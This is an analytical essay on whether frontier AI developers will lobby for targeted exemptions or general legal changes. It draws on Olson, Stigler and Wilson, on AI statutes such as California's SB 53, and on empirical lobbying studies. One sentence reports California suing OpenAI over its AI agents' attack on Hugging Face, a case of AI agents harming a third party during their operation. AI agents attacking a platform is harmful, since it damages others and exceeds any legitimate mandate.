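# Will frontier AI developers seek targeted exemptions or changes to general rules?

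## Exemptions, general rule changes and the laws that bind AI developers

Companies that find a law too burdensome can seek a targeted exemption, which frees one company, a defined class of companies or one industry from a rule that still applies to others. They can also seek a general rule change, which alters the law for everyone it covers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have reason to want relief from several bodies of law at once. It is unclear whether they will mostly seek exemptions or general changes.

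Whether AI developers seek exemptions or general rule changes matters even to people who have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a developer fears lawsuits over harm that its models cause. A legislature could bar such suits against AI developers, or it could cap damages in every product case. Someone hurt by a defective ladder would keep all her rights under the exemption but lose some of them under the general cap, although no ladder maker asked for the change. The comparison is different for AI safety. An exemption removes the rule where the new danger lies, but courts go on applying it in other industries, and a later legislature can restore it for AI by deleting a clause. A general change leaves no working rule to return to, though it probably also meets more opposition, since more people stand to lose by it.

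Relief of either kind comes in several legal forms. A liability shield is any law that removes or limits a company's duty to pay for harm it causes. A safe harbor protects those who meet stated conditions from liability or penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, is both a liability shield and a safe harbor because it would protect frontier developers from liability if they publish safety documents and do not cause harm intentionally or recklessly. A regulatory sandbox lets an agency suspend or relax rules for approved companies for a limited time. Preemption is federal law overriding state law on the same subject.

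Economists also distinguish outcomes by who benefits. A collective good benefits every member of a group, including those who did not help obtain it, so members are tempted to free ride by leaving the work to others. A private good, such as a contract or a waiver, benefits only the company that sought it.

### The scale of targeting

A plain split between exemptions and general changes is too coarse for real requests, many of which fall somewhere in between. A scale with four steps sorts them better, by who benefits:

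1. One company. In 1851 Illinois chartered the Illinois Central Railroad and freed it from ordinary taxes in return for a share of its receipts.
2. A class set by a threshold or condition. The federal Family and Medical Leave Act leaves out private employers with fewer than fifty workers.
3. A whole industry. Farms need not pay the overtime rate that federal law requires of most other employers.
4. Everyone. In 2017 Congress cut the federal income tax rate to 21 percent for all ordinary corporations.

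A provision's classification depends on who actually benefits, whatever its wording. Some clauses of the Tax Reform Act of 1986 identified a single company by the date and state of its incorporation, without naming it. Although worded as conditions that any company might meet, each favored only one, so they belong at the first step.

### The developers and the laws that bind them

There is no official list of frontier developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, covers five companies in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Its median estimates of their computing power at the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at OpenAI to about 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. Microsoft, which some lists include, and the leading Chinese laboratories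 are borderline cases. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that the Chinese laboratories count as frontier developers in principle, because they compete globally on capability with fewer chips. But they are much smaller businesses. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

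The five American developers do not all have the same stake in the law. Google and Meta run large businesses outside frontier AI, which give them other reasons to care about copyright or product liability, while OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI. A general change might therefore be worth more to Google than to Anthropic, even if both would welcome an AI exemption equally.

Much of the law that binds AI developers predates them. Negligence law makes anyone who fails to take reasonable care pay for the resulting harm. Product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for defective products, though whether an AI model is a "product" remains contested. Copyright law applies both to a developer that copies books to train a model and to a school that photocopies them. Broad consumer and nuisance statutes also apply to developers. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued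 OpenAI over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance provisions, neither of which mentions AI. The attorney general argues that a developer must operate safely and lawfully "like any business".

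Some newer laws apply only to AI. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York passed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes what the laws have in common. They define a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Broadly, every developer of such a model must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and assess catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires independent audits from 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

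The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the American rules do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the regimes. In Europe, basic duties such as having a copyright policy begin at 10²³ operations, and safety duties begin at 10²⁵. Public estimates from May 2026 put about eighteen models above the European safety threshold and three above the American one. Both counts are almost certainly too low, since developers seldom publish how many operations they used, but the gap still gives some idea of the difference in scope.

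Congress has passed no comparable safety statute. The federal government has relied on voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and on export controls, which govern what may go to foreign buyers and users. Export controls are general law, but officials can apply them to a single company. On June 12, 2026, the government used them to bar non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models.

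### Two cases that blur the distinction

SB 53 uses general definitions, but Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers only about five to eight companies. With so few companies covered, every amendment is a targeted benefit or a targeted burden. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's 2025 analysis of the bill lists changes that legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which relieved every large developer. They also raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, which relieved developers with revenues between the two figures but not Google or Meta. Neither amendment affected companies outside AI, so both belong at the class step.

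A legislator could fairly object that this makes a sensible threshold sound like a favor. The lawmakers behind SB 53 wanted to track the most dangerous systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the statute's text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If risk rises with scale, a rule for large developers is well aimed. The scale of targeting records who gains from a change, but not whether they should.

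It also doesn't record whether a request would loosen or tighten a company's duties. In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A request for stricter duties on a handful of companies, including the one asking, falls on the same step as a request for looser ones. Each request therefore needs a second label, either relief or burden. Requests for burdens also deserve some suspicion, because a duty that one company already meets may cost its rivals more.

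The class can also change size without an amendment. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A concession that benefits six companies today could benefit dozens by then. Developers can also begin pressing for a narrower class without a new bill, because the statute directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), treats which companies the law should cover as one of the design choices still to be made.

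Preemption is harder to classify. It is general in form, since a federal override of state law holds for everyone. But if the state laws it displaces are the only ones written for one industry, and Congress puts nothing in their place, the practical result is an industry exemption. The proposal that came closest to this was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99–1 to strip from a budget bill in July 2025. It covered laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Banks and employers use such systems too, so the benefit would have spread well beyond developers.

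Later proposals have been narrower or have offered federal safety requirements in exchange. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development and put federal safety duties in their place. It exempts "laws of general applicability", so negligence suits could still be brought. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to pair an override of state AI laws with a federal duty of care and a power to stop releases. SB 53 takes a gentler approach by letting California designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's. A developer that opts into that standard and meets it also satisfies the state's reporting duty.

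Preemption limited to AI laws belongs at the industry step, however general its form, with a note of whether a federal rule comes with it. Legislators passed the frontier statutes because they thought general law inadequate for these models, and only AI companies benefit from removing them. A developer could argue that overriding these statutes is not an exemption, because it only returns the industry to the law that applies to everyone else. This argument has some merit, since a company free of SB 53 can still face a negligence suit, whereas a company with a liability shield is held to less than general law requires.

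### Three rival forecasts

A forecast about what developers will seek is of little use unless evidence could contradict it. The relevant evidence is their requests, meaning documented attempts by a developer, or a group it funds, to get a legislature, agency or court to change a specific legal duty. Lobbying reports, letters on bills and comments to agencies record requests but miss private conversations. They therefore probably undercount requests for the narrowest favors, which companies have the least reason to make in public.

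Free riding is one reason to expect developers to mainly seek exemptions, because a company that pays to change the law for everyone gives most of the benefit to others. If so, most requests should fall at the company, class and industry steps, even where a broader request was possible. For example, a developer would ask for a liability shield for AI rather than join a campaign to limit damages for all defendants. Heavy spending by developers on changes that apply to every industry would be evidence against this forecast.

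Others may expect developers to seek mainly general changes, because a favor to a few very rich companies is hard to defend in public and easy to repeal. Developers would then join broad business coalitions and ask for changes such as a copyright exception for anyone who analyzes text by computer, or new limits on all product liability suits. It would be strong evidence for this forecast if a developer turned down a targeted exemption it could get in order to hold out for a general change. The forecast would look doubtful if developers accepted targeted exemptions whenever a legislature offered them.

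Another possibility is that the choice depends on the opposition and on which body decides. This forecast is the most plausible, but it is also the easiest to misuse because almost any mixture of requests can seem to fit it. It therefore has to specify in advance which conditions should lead to which requests. Agencies that rule on one applicant at a time should draw requests for one company. Legislatures should draw class or industry requests while opponents are unorganized. Once an organized opponent such as publishers or trial lawyers fights back, the requests should either become broader to bring in allies or come with conditions and duties. If a developer asked agencies and legislatures for the same breadth of relief, however strong the opposition, that would be evidence against the forecast.

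Requests about SB 53 and similar statutes can distort the count. Nobody can ask for a change that benefits all industries in a law that covers eight companies, so every request about such a law scores low on the scale and seems to favor the exemption forecast, though it is almost no evidence of what the developer would have preferred. Copyright, negligence and product liability provide better evidence because those rules cover everyone, and a company has to decide how much of the rule to try to change.

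## What collective action theory predicts

Whether a company seeks an exemption or a change to the general rule depends partly on who else will help pay for the campaign. The economist Mancur Olson analyzed why a group may fail to pay for something that all its members want. The forecast that frontier developers will mainly seek exemptions rests on this problem, but Olson's theory supports the forecast less than it seems to because the group is so small.

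### Olson's theory of groups

In the first half of the twentieth century, political scientists generally assumed that people with a common interest would organize to pursue it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this doesn't follow, even if every member of the group is rational and would gain. He imagined a competitive industry whose producers all want a tariff. Lobbying and advertising for it cost money. But a tariff raises the price every producer receives, including those who paid nothing, and no small producer's contribution noticeably changes the odds of getting it. Each producer therefore does best by keeping its money and hoping the others pay. If they all do that, there is no lobby and probably no tariff.

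The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume, who thought that two neighbors could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the burden to the rest. Olson later worked out how this difficulty changes with the group's size and with inequality among its members.

Olson divided groups into three kinds. In a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from the collective good that it would provide the good alone. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough that the others notice when one stops contributing. It may get the good, but only with some coordination. In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, so the group doesn't get the good unless its organization can punish those who don't contribute or reward those who do. His examples of such rewards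 include the medical journals and the help with malpractice suits that the American Medical Association offered its members. He thought the association's political power was a by-product of those services.

The condition for a privileged group is simple to write down. Let V<sub>g</sub> be the gain to the whole group, V<sub>i</sub> the gain to one member, and C the total cost of obtaining the good. The member's share of the gain is F<sub>i</sub> = V<sub>i</sub>/V<sub>g</sub>. Olson expected the group to get the good if, for some member,

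F<sub>i</sub> > C/V<sub>g</sub>.

In words, one member's share of the gain must exceed the cost divided by the total gain. Multiplying both sides by V<sub>g</sub> gives V<sub>i</sub> > C, which simply means that one member's own gain exceeds the entire cost.

Even a privileged group usually gets too little of the good. A member paying alone stops when another dollar of spending would bring it less than a dollar. A member that receives 35 percent of the group's gain therefore stops once another dollar would bring the group less than about $2.86, although the group would still gain from more spending. Members with smaller shares would have stopped sooner, so they add nothing. The largest member pays for nearly everything, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The largest member can threaten to cut its spending unless the others contribute, but the threat isn't very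 credible, because it would lose more than they would.

Olson used this reasoning to explain why business is so well organized. A congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s listed 1,247 organizations, excluding Indian tribes, and 825 of them represented business. Most industries contain few enough firms to form a privileged or intermediate group, whereas workers, consumers and farmers number in the thousands or millions. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than twenty members. A single large firm with its own special interest in a law, which Olson called a "group of one", is in an even better position because it has no free riders and can hire a lobbyist itself.

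Business as a whole, however, is a latent group. The National Association of Manufacturers claimed to represent thousands of firms, but about 5 percent of them supplied half its money, and it often failed to stop measures it opposed. Olson thought this explained why particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes while business in general could not stop progressive taxation.

A company should pay for a campaign for a general change if it would gain more than the whole campaign costs (V<sub>i</sub> > C), even if many others also gain. The theory therefore doesn't necessarily favor industry exemptions over changes for everyone. Olson admitted this possibility in a footnote but dismissed it as trivial in practice, since he assumed that no member of a large group gains that much. Frontier developers may well be an exception. A company that trains its models on millions of books could gain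 more from a general copyright exception than it would spend to get one, however many schools and libraries also benefited.

One objection to the theory is that large groups do organize, and some of them win. Posner (1974) pointed out in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that agriculture, organized labor and the professions had all obtained protective laws. Large groups have votes, and they need little from each member. For example, 10,000 firms giving $1 each raise as much as ten firms giving $1,000 each. Olson answered that successful large organizations sell or enforce something besides politics, as the medical association did. His answer was plausible but untested at the time, and economists have since used company data to test his account. The objection matters less for AI developers, because a handful of companies with few employees can't offer legislators many votes and have to rely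 on money, argument and allies.

### An invented example

Suppose five developers want to change a rule that binds them all. All figures in this example are invented. The change would be worth $400m to the five together, and winning it would cost $100m, or 25 percent of the gain. Their shares of the gain are 35, 24, 20, 13 and 8 percent, or $140m, $96m, $80m, $52m and $32m. Only the largest developer's share exceeds 25 percent, so only it would profit from paying for the whole campaign. It would net $40m, while the second-largest would lose $4m.

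The group is therefore privileged, and Olson's theory predicts that it will get its general change, even though the other four developers pay nothing and collect $260m. The prediction would also hold if companies outside AI gained another $3.6bn from the same change. The largest developer's share of the total gain would fall to 3.5 percent, but the cost would fall to 2.5 percent of that gain, so the developer would still net $40m.

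Suppose the largest developer instead seeks an exemption for itself alone. The exemption is worth $170m to it, which is the same $140m as before plus $30m that it earns because its rivals must still follow the rule. If the exemption costs only $60m to win, the developer nets $110m, far more than it would from the general change.

The $70m difference comes from two assumptions and has little to do with free riding. The assumption that the developer profits when its rivals are bound adds $30m, and the assumption that a narrow request is cheaper to win adds $40m. Without them, the exemption would be worth $140m, cost $100m and net $40m, the same as the general change. Free riding does reduce what the largest developer gains from the general change. If the other four developers paid their proportionate shares, the largest would pay $35m and net $105m. When they refuse, it nets $40m, which is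 still no worse than an otherwise identical exemption.

The analysis so far has assumed that lobbying always succeeds. In practice it can fail, and the company spends the money either way, so its expected net gain is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. Suppose the exemption has a 0.3 chance of passing and the general change a 0.8 chance, because legislators dislike being seen to do a favor for one rich company.

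| Request by the largest developer | Gain | Cost | Net if success is certain | Chance of success | Expected net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General change, paying alone | $140m | $100m | $40m | 0.8 | $12m |
| Exemption for itself | $170m | $60m | $110m | 0.3 | −$9m |

The largest developer should now pay for the general change rather than the exemption, even though four rivals will benefit without paying. The exemption would become the better choice again only if its chance of success rose above about 0.42.

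Olson's theory alone does not predict that a small group will seek exemptions. That prediction also requires premises about how much a company gains when its rivals must still follow the rule, who will oppose the exemption, and how visible it will be. Other writers have theories of each.

### Rivals and newcomers

Olson thought that firms want fewer competitors in their market but welcome allies when they lobby for a tariff or a tax cut, because one firm's benefit does not use up another's. This is too simple for companies that sell to the same customers. If a rule change cuts every developer's costs, competition will probably force them to pass some of the savings on to customers through lower prices. A developer that alone received the relief could keep more of it.

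The economist George Stigler made a similar argument about newcomers in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He asked why the oil industry had obtained import quotas, which cost consumers $5bn or more a year, when it would have found $2.5bn in cash equally attractive. His answer was that existing refiners would have to share a cash subsidy with every company that entered the business, and companies would keep entering until each one's share was small. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, noting that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

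A liability shield open to any AI company resembles a cash subsidy, since newcomers would share in it. Stigler's reasoning suggests that established developers should prefer relief that newcomers can't get, or new duties that newcomers find hard to meet. But they have less reason to exclude newcomers who would arrive slowly, and Stigler expected an industry to prefer cash if new supply responds slowly to higher profits. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so an industry-wide shield might keep most of its value to established developers for years.

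Posner objected that dissipation doesn't explain the quotas, because the government could have paid only the oil companies that existed on a certain date. It had paid airlines and shipping lines for years without attracting many new ones. Stigler had allowed for this, since he claimed only that subsidies dissipate unless some "acceptable device" limits the list of beneficiaries. The disagreement is over whether legislators and the public will accept a closed list. If they will, a company can keep its benefit without controlling entry, but the benefit will be a visible targeted exemption.

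Stigler's paper also helps explain why a large company might avoid joint requests. It argues that politicians give small firms more than their size would earn them in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Posner doubted that this is a general rule, because small firms have fewer employees to vote. Still, the raised revenue threshold in California's SB 53 fits the pattern, since it helped only smaller developers. If the pattern holds, the largest developer would get less from an industry-wide deal than its market share suggests, so it would have a reason to ask for something of its own.

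Three years later, by contrast, Stigler (1974) argued in *Free Riders and Collective Action* that companies in one industry typically have different interests, which gives many of them good reason to take part in joint efforts. As Posner explained the idea, government help can take many forms, such as a tariff, a subsidy or a limit on entry, and each form suits some companies better than others. A company that stays out of the campaign may still get help, but in a form that its rivals chose.

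This reason for joining is probably strong among AI developers. If a shield protects developers who publish safety plans, a company that already publishes one might qualify with almost no extra effort. Another company might prefer a shield that covers openly released models. Each would want to take part in the drafting from the start, and developers have formed joint bodies as well as lobbying alone. So free riding may be rarer in this industry than Olson's theory suggests.

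The differences that bring companies into a coalition also make it hard for them to agree. Posner, drawing on the theory of cartels, argued that members with more similar interests reach a common position more easily and are less likely to defect. A defender of Stigler can reply that he was explaining why companies join, and that a company may join partly to stop the others from asking for something it dislikes. That seems right, but it means an observer can infer less from membership. A lobby whose members have different interests will tend to request what none of them minds, such as preemption of state laws, while each member lobbies separately for the provision it cares about. A developer could therefore be sincere in its joint request and still spend more on a private one.

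### Who bears the cost

The invented example assumed that opponents would make the exemption harder to pass, but a narrow favor may escape notice. Economists usually expect it to. Kahn's *The Politics of Unregulation* summarizes their claim that a small group of beneficiaries lobbies more effectively than the larger group that loses. Stigler's explanation was that a voter who loses a little from a policy has no reason to find out about it, let alone fight it.

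Stigler tested this on occupational licensing, which raises the incomes of a trade's members by limiting who may practice it. Opposition should be stronger when the customers are few and organized. Among the professions he compared, about 40 percent of members worked for an employer in the fully licensed ones, compared with almost 90 percent in the unlicensed ones. Employers have the means and the motive to resist paying more. Veterinarians' customers are mostly livestock farmers, and states where livestock was more important began licensing veterinarians later. These are crude comparisons across twenty occupations, and he claimed only modest support from them.

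The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned the distinction into a general scheme in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), classifying policies by whether their benefits and costs are each concentrated on a few people or spread over many. If benefits are concentrated and costs are diffuse, the well-organized beneficiaries get their way quietly, which Wilson called client politics. If both are concentrated, organized groups fight, and neither side wins everything. If benefits are diffuse and costs are concentrated, a policy usually needs a political entrepreneur, someone who makes a career or a cause out of rousing the public. If both are diffuse, the outcome depends mostly on public opinion.

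Wilson's scheme yields the testable prediction that developers will ask for broader changes in copyright law than in liability law. In liability, the future victims of AI are diffuse and mostly don't know who they are, but trial lawyers are organized. A cap on damages in every product case would threaten most of the lawyers' business, while a shield for AI developers would take only a small part of it, so developers should find the shield easier to get. In copyright, publishers and record companies stand to lose a great deal from any exception that covers AI training. Widening the exception to cover research and teaching might not increase their losses much, and it would bring in universities and libraries as allies.

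The scheme has trouble explaining laws that diffuse groups win. Posner listed several from around 1970, including truth-in-lending rules and car safety standards, that interest groups had not obviously procured. Wilson credited such laws to political entrepreneurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Senator Howard Metzenbaum, who worked for laws that helped unions and the poor and could expect their votes in return. But this explanation makes prediction harder, because nobody can say in advance when an entrepreneur will appear. Someone using the scheme may also overlook people who bear a policy's costs. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws looked like a concentrated benefit with diffuse costs, yet almost every senator voted against it. It would have taken power from state legislators and governors, who are among the best-organized groups in American politics.

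### Special benefits in general language

If visibility makes an exemption hard to win, a company can try to make the exemption less visible. Jonathan Macey, a law professor, argued in *Promoting Public-Regarding Legislation Through Statutory Interpretation* (1986) that interest groups and legislators often write a special benefit into a statute that seems to serve a public purpose, because an open favor would invite opposition. Posner had already asked why policy debates contain so much public-interest rhetoric if regulation mainly serves private groups, and he tentatively drew an answer from the economics of fraud. He suggested that sellers mislead buyers more often when the goods are hard to check, and that statutes are very hard to check.

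In the invented example, general wording would help the largest developer if it raised the exemption's chance of passing from 0.3 to above 0.42. The public would bear part of that cost, and voters would have to study a provision's definitions and thresholds to learn that only one company meets them.

A skeptic could object that Macey's argument makes the exemption forecast impossible to refute, because a request in narrow language counts as an exemption and a request in general language counts as a hidden one. Posner made a similar complaint about economic theories of regulation, which he thought could be stretched to fit almost any observation. The scale of targeting avoids this problem because it classifies provisions by who benefits. Calling a generally worded provision a hidden exemption then requires evidence that few companies qualify, which is usually available from the definitions.

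General wording also carries a risk for the company that seeks it. Macey wanted courts to read such statutes according to their stated public purposes, so that a benefit written in general terms would go to everyone the wording covers. Elhauge, in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, questioned whether interest-group theory, even if accurate, justifies this and similar proposals by many other scholars. Whoever is right, a developer has to consider what a judge might do. If it expected a court to extend its exemption to its rivals, it would lose the $30m it hoped to earn from their staying bound by the rule. The exemption would then need a probability of passing above about 0.51, rather than 0.42, to be worth more than the general change.

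## Statistical studies of how firms lobby

Olson had little data on what each company spent on politics, so he illustrated his theory with lists of organizations and their members. Since 1995 a federal law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, has required lobbyists to report who pays them, how much they receive and which subjects they raise with officials. Researchers have used the reports to study which companies lobby and whether they do it alone or through a trade association.

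Lobbying reports seldom show what a company asked for. A company lobbying alone may want a general rule change, and an association may want an exemption for its industry, so who lobbies is only a rough guide to who would benefit. Studies of relief from the tariffs on Chinese goods have better evidence of what companies wanted, because the government published each request and its outcome.

### Concentration and the decision to lobby

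If Olson was right, companies in concentrated industries, where a few firms produce most of the output, should be more active in politics, because one of them is more likely to gain enough to pay for a campaign alone. Hansen, Mitchell and Drope (2005), in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action*, tested this on 1,167 companies, made up of the Fortune 1000 and the largest foreign investors in the United States. For the 1999–2000 election cycle, they recorded whether each company lobbied, gave "soft money" to a political party, or had a political action committee (PAC), a fund that gives to candidates. Two-thirds of the companies did at least one of these things.

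Earlier studies had mostly found no effect of concentration, but they might have defined the markets wrongly. When Coca-Cola tried to buy Dr Pepper in 1986, for example, the two sides disagreed over whether the market was soft drinks or all beverages. Hansen and colleagues therefore used eight measures of market structure, including the four largest firms' share of sales, the number of firms, and the company's own share. The measures agreed poorly. The four largest firms' share in the Census Bureau's broad categories had a correlation of only 0.24 with their share in Standard & Poor's categories.

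None of the eight measures predicted PAC giving, lobbying or soft money in the direction Olson's theory requires. For PAC giving, three were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Other economists had suggested that political activity peaks at moderate concentration, because very concentrated industries don't need the government's help. That pattern appeared in only two of 32 models, both for soft money.

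Characteristics of the individual company were better predictors. Companies with more federal court actions, more dealings with federal agencies or larger government contracts were more likely to lobby in almost every model. The same characteristics did not predict soft-money donations, which are hard to tie to any particular favor. Companies also spent more on lobbying, the activity easiest to tie to a particular favor. Those that lobbied spent an average of $1.0 million on it, compared with $229,000 for soft-money donors and $149,000 for PACs. Hansen and colleagues concluded that much business lobbying is aimed at private goods, on which others cannot free ride.

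This supports the forecast that AI developers will seek exemptions, though less strongly than it first appears. A government contract benefits a single company, but it doesn't exempt that company from a rule. A company that is often in court might also respond by lobbying to change the law for everyone. Cause may also run the other way. The researchers corrected for the possibility that lobbying wins contracts, but assumed that it doesn't produce dealings with agencies. Their count of those dealings includes letters answering requests for legal exemptions, so a company that sought an exemption would have raised its own count.

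Industry concentration did not predict political activity, but that does not clearly refute Olson either. Even in a crowded industry, a Fortune 1000 company may gain enough to pay for a campaign by itself. Revenue, which probably tracks the size of that gain better than market share does, predicted political activity in nearly every model.

More than 70 percent of the politically active companies belonged to politically active associations, compared with 13 percent of the inactive companies. If companies mainly want favors for themselves, it is odd that so many pay association dues. Hansen and colleagues suggested that members may use an association for their own ends, such as learning what their rivals are planning. Stigler's idea that companies join to influence the form of the benefit would also explain their membership.

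### Lobbying alone or through an association

Bombardini and Trebbi, in *Competition and Political Organization* (2012), studied whether companies lobby alone or through associations. They collected reports of lobbying on trade from 1999 to 2001, matched more than 3,400 clients to industries, and calculated the share of each industry's lobbying spending that came from individual companies. Individual companies accounted for more than 90 percent of spending in roughly half of the industries, and associations accounted for more than 90 percent in 15 to 20 percent of them.

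They explain the difference with a model of two American companies. Each makes a different product and competes with a foreign rival that makes an identical one, so it can charge no more than the rival's cost plus any tariff. The companies can lobby separately, each for a tariff on its own product, or jointly through an association for a tariff on both. Joint lobbying suffers from free riding, so the association asks for too low a tariff. The drawback of lobbying alone is that if only one product's price rises, some customers switch to the other American product.

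Invented figures, put through the model's demand formula, illustrate the size of this drawback. Suppose the keenest customer would pay $10 more than a product costs to make, each extra dollar on the price loses one sale, and the tariff is $1. If the two products are unrelated, a company earns $9 from a tariff on its own product, whether or not the other product gets one too. If they are close substitutes, at 0.8 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the company earns $2.78 from a tariff on its own product alone but $5.00 from a tariff on both. Past some degree of similarity, joint lobbying is the better choice despite free riding. The model leaves out new competitors, who were Stigler's main concern.

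The data fit the theory reasonably well. Bombardini and Trebbi sorted industries into thirds by how readily buyers switch between their products. The share of lobbying done by individual companies was 18 percentage points higher in the least substitutable third than in the most substitutable third, and 28 points higher than in the middle third. But these figures describe an underlying tendency inferred by the statistical model, not the recorded share. Individual companies did all the lobbying in about 40 percent of the industries, and the model assigns some of those industries a tendency above 100 percent. On the recorded share, the differences were only 3.6 and 5.7 points. The middle third, not the most substitutable one, lobbied jointly the most, which is also a little awkward for the theory.

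Individual companies also did a larger share of the lobbying in more concentrated industries. Their share was about 1.4 points higher when the four largest firms' share of output was ten points higher, or 0.7 to 0.8 points higher once the model also included substitutability and other measures of competition. This doesn't contradict Hansen and colleagues, who studied whether a company lobbies at all. Concentration may have little effect on that decision and still affect whether the company acts alone.

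Joint lobbying may also work better. In a 2009 working-paper version, the same economists found that industries where associations' share of lobbying was one standard deviation (40 points) higher had tariffs 5.4 percent higher. Their other trade barriers were 31.5 to 37.7 percent higher, depending on the measure. To get closer to cause and effect, the economists used only the part of joint lobbying that geography predicts, since neighboring companies should find it easier to organize. This method is open to doubt because an industry concentrated in a few districts also has concentrated votes there and might win protection without an association.

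The economists could not explain why associations did better, though they suggested that officials might find an association's information more useful. They acknowledged that the result is also in tension with one part of their theory, in which having more firms in an industry encourages joint lobbying only if associations are less effective than companies acting alone.

Kim (2017), in *Political Cleavages within Industry*, assembled lobbying data on all publicly traded American manufacturers and found that productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if their products were distinctive. Distinctive products also had lower tariffs. An exporter of such a product has no collective action problem, because hardly anyone else benefits from the change, and domestic producers needn't fear losing customers to a similar import. The reports that Bombardini and Trebbi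 used show that a company lobbied on trade, but not whether it wanted tariffs raised or cut. Some of the industries that lobbied company by company may therefore have had little protection because their exporters lobbied for lower tariffs.

Godwin and colleagues, in *Allocating Lobbying Resources between Private and Collective Rents*, modeled how a firm divides its lobbying between gains that it alone would receive and gains that it would share. They expected competition for the same gain to reduce spending in most cases, and they tested the model on the decisions of 62 firms, a small sample. By this reasoning, a favor that several developers want, such as a large government contract, might attract less lobbying than its value suggests, and an obscure exemption that only one of them needs might attract more.

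### Relief from the tariffs on Chinese goods

In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing new tariffs on imports from China, and within two years they covered most of those imports. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) let companies request exemptions for individual products. It received nearly 53,000 requests and denied 87 percent. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that no single factor was essential to a decision. The auditors found that USTR had not fully documented its procedures and so could not be sure it had treated requests consistently.

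Tariff exemptions applied to products, so every importer of an exempted product could claim one. One company's request could therefore benefit its rivals too, unless nobody else imported the product. Companies could have waited for a rival to apply, but nearly 4,800 companies and other bodies filed requests, probably because an exemption was worth far more than the effort of applying. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, estimated from share prices that an approval added about $51 million to the value of the median company in their sample.

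One study examined 7,015 requests for tariff exemptions from publicly traded companies, of which the US Trade Representative approved 1,022, or 14.6 percent. It measured each company's lobbying and campaign donations, relative to its assets, in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed. A company whose donations to Republicans, who held the presidency when the requests were decided, were one standard deviation higher was 3.9 percentage points more likely to win approval. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered the chance by 3.4 points. One standard deviation more lobbying raised it by 2.2 points, but when the study compared companies within the same state, only the effects of donations remained statistically significant.

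Fotak and colleagues estimated that political spending produced a net 94 extra approvals, about a tenth of the total. The number of companies that won or lost relief because of their politics was larger, since the net figure offsets wins against losses. Even so, the official criteria mattered more. USTR approved almost no requests for products on lists drawn from "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan for its strategic industries, and it was less likely to approve products that the applicant could buy elsewhere. Swenson (2025), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade War Tariff Exemptions on U.S. Trade*, also found that approvals fitted the stated criteria.

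For comparison, Fotak and colleagues studied 14,671 requests for relief from the steel and aluminum tariffs. The Commerce Department handled these requests and invited public objections, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Neither donations nor lobbying had a detectable effect on the outcomes. Fotak and colleagues credited the closer oversight, which is probably part of the explanation. But the department approved almost 89 percent of the requests, which left less room for favoritism, and the products were different.

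A less cynical reading is that lobbying helped officials learn who the tariffs were really hurting. *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* (Yan 2025) analyzes 52,745 exclusion requests and the lobbying reports that specifically mentioned these tariffs. Requests from companies that had lobbied succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for the rest. The gap was about 5 percentage points after controlling for industry, timing and product characteristics. Of the 203 corporate groups that lobbied, 89 won no exclusions.

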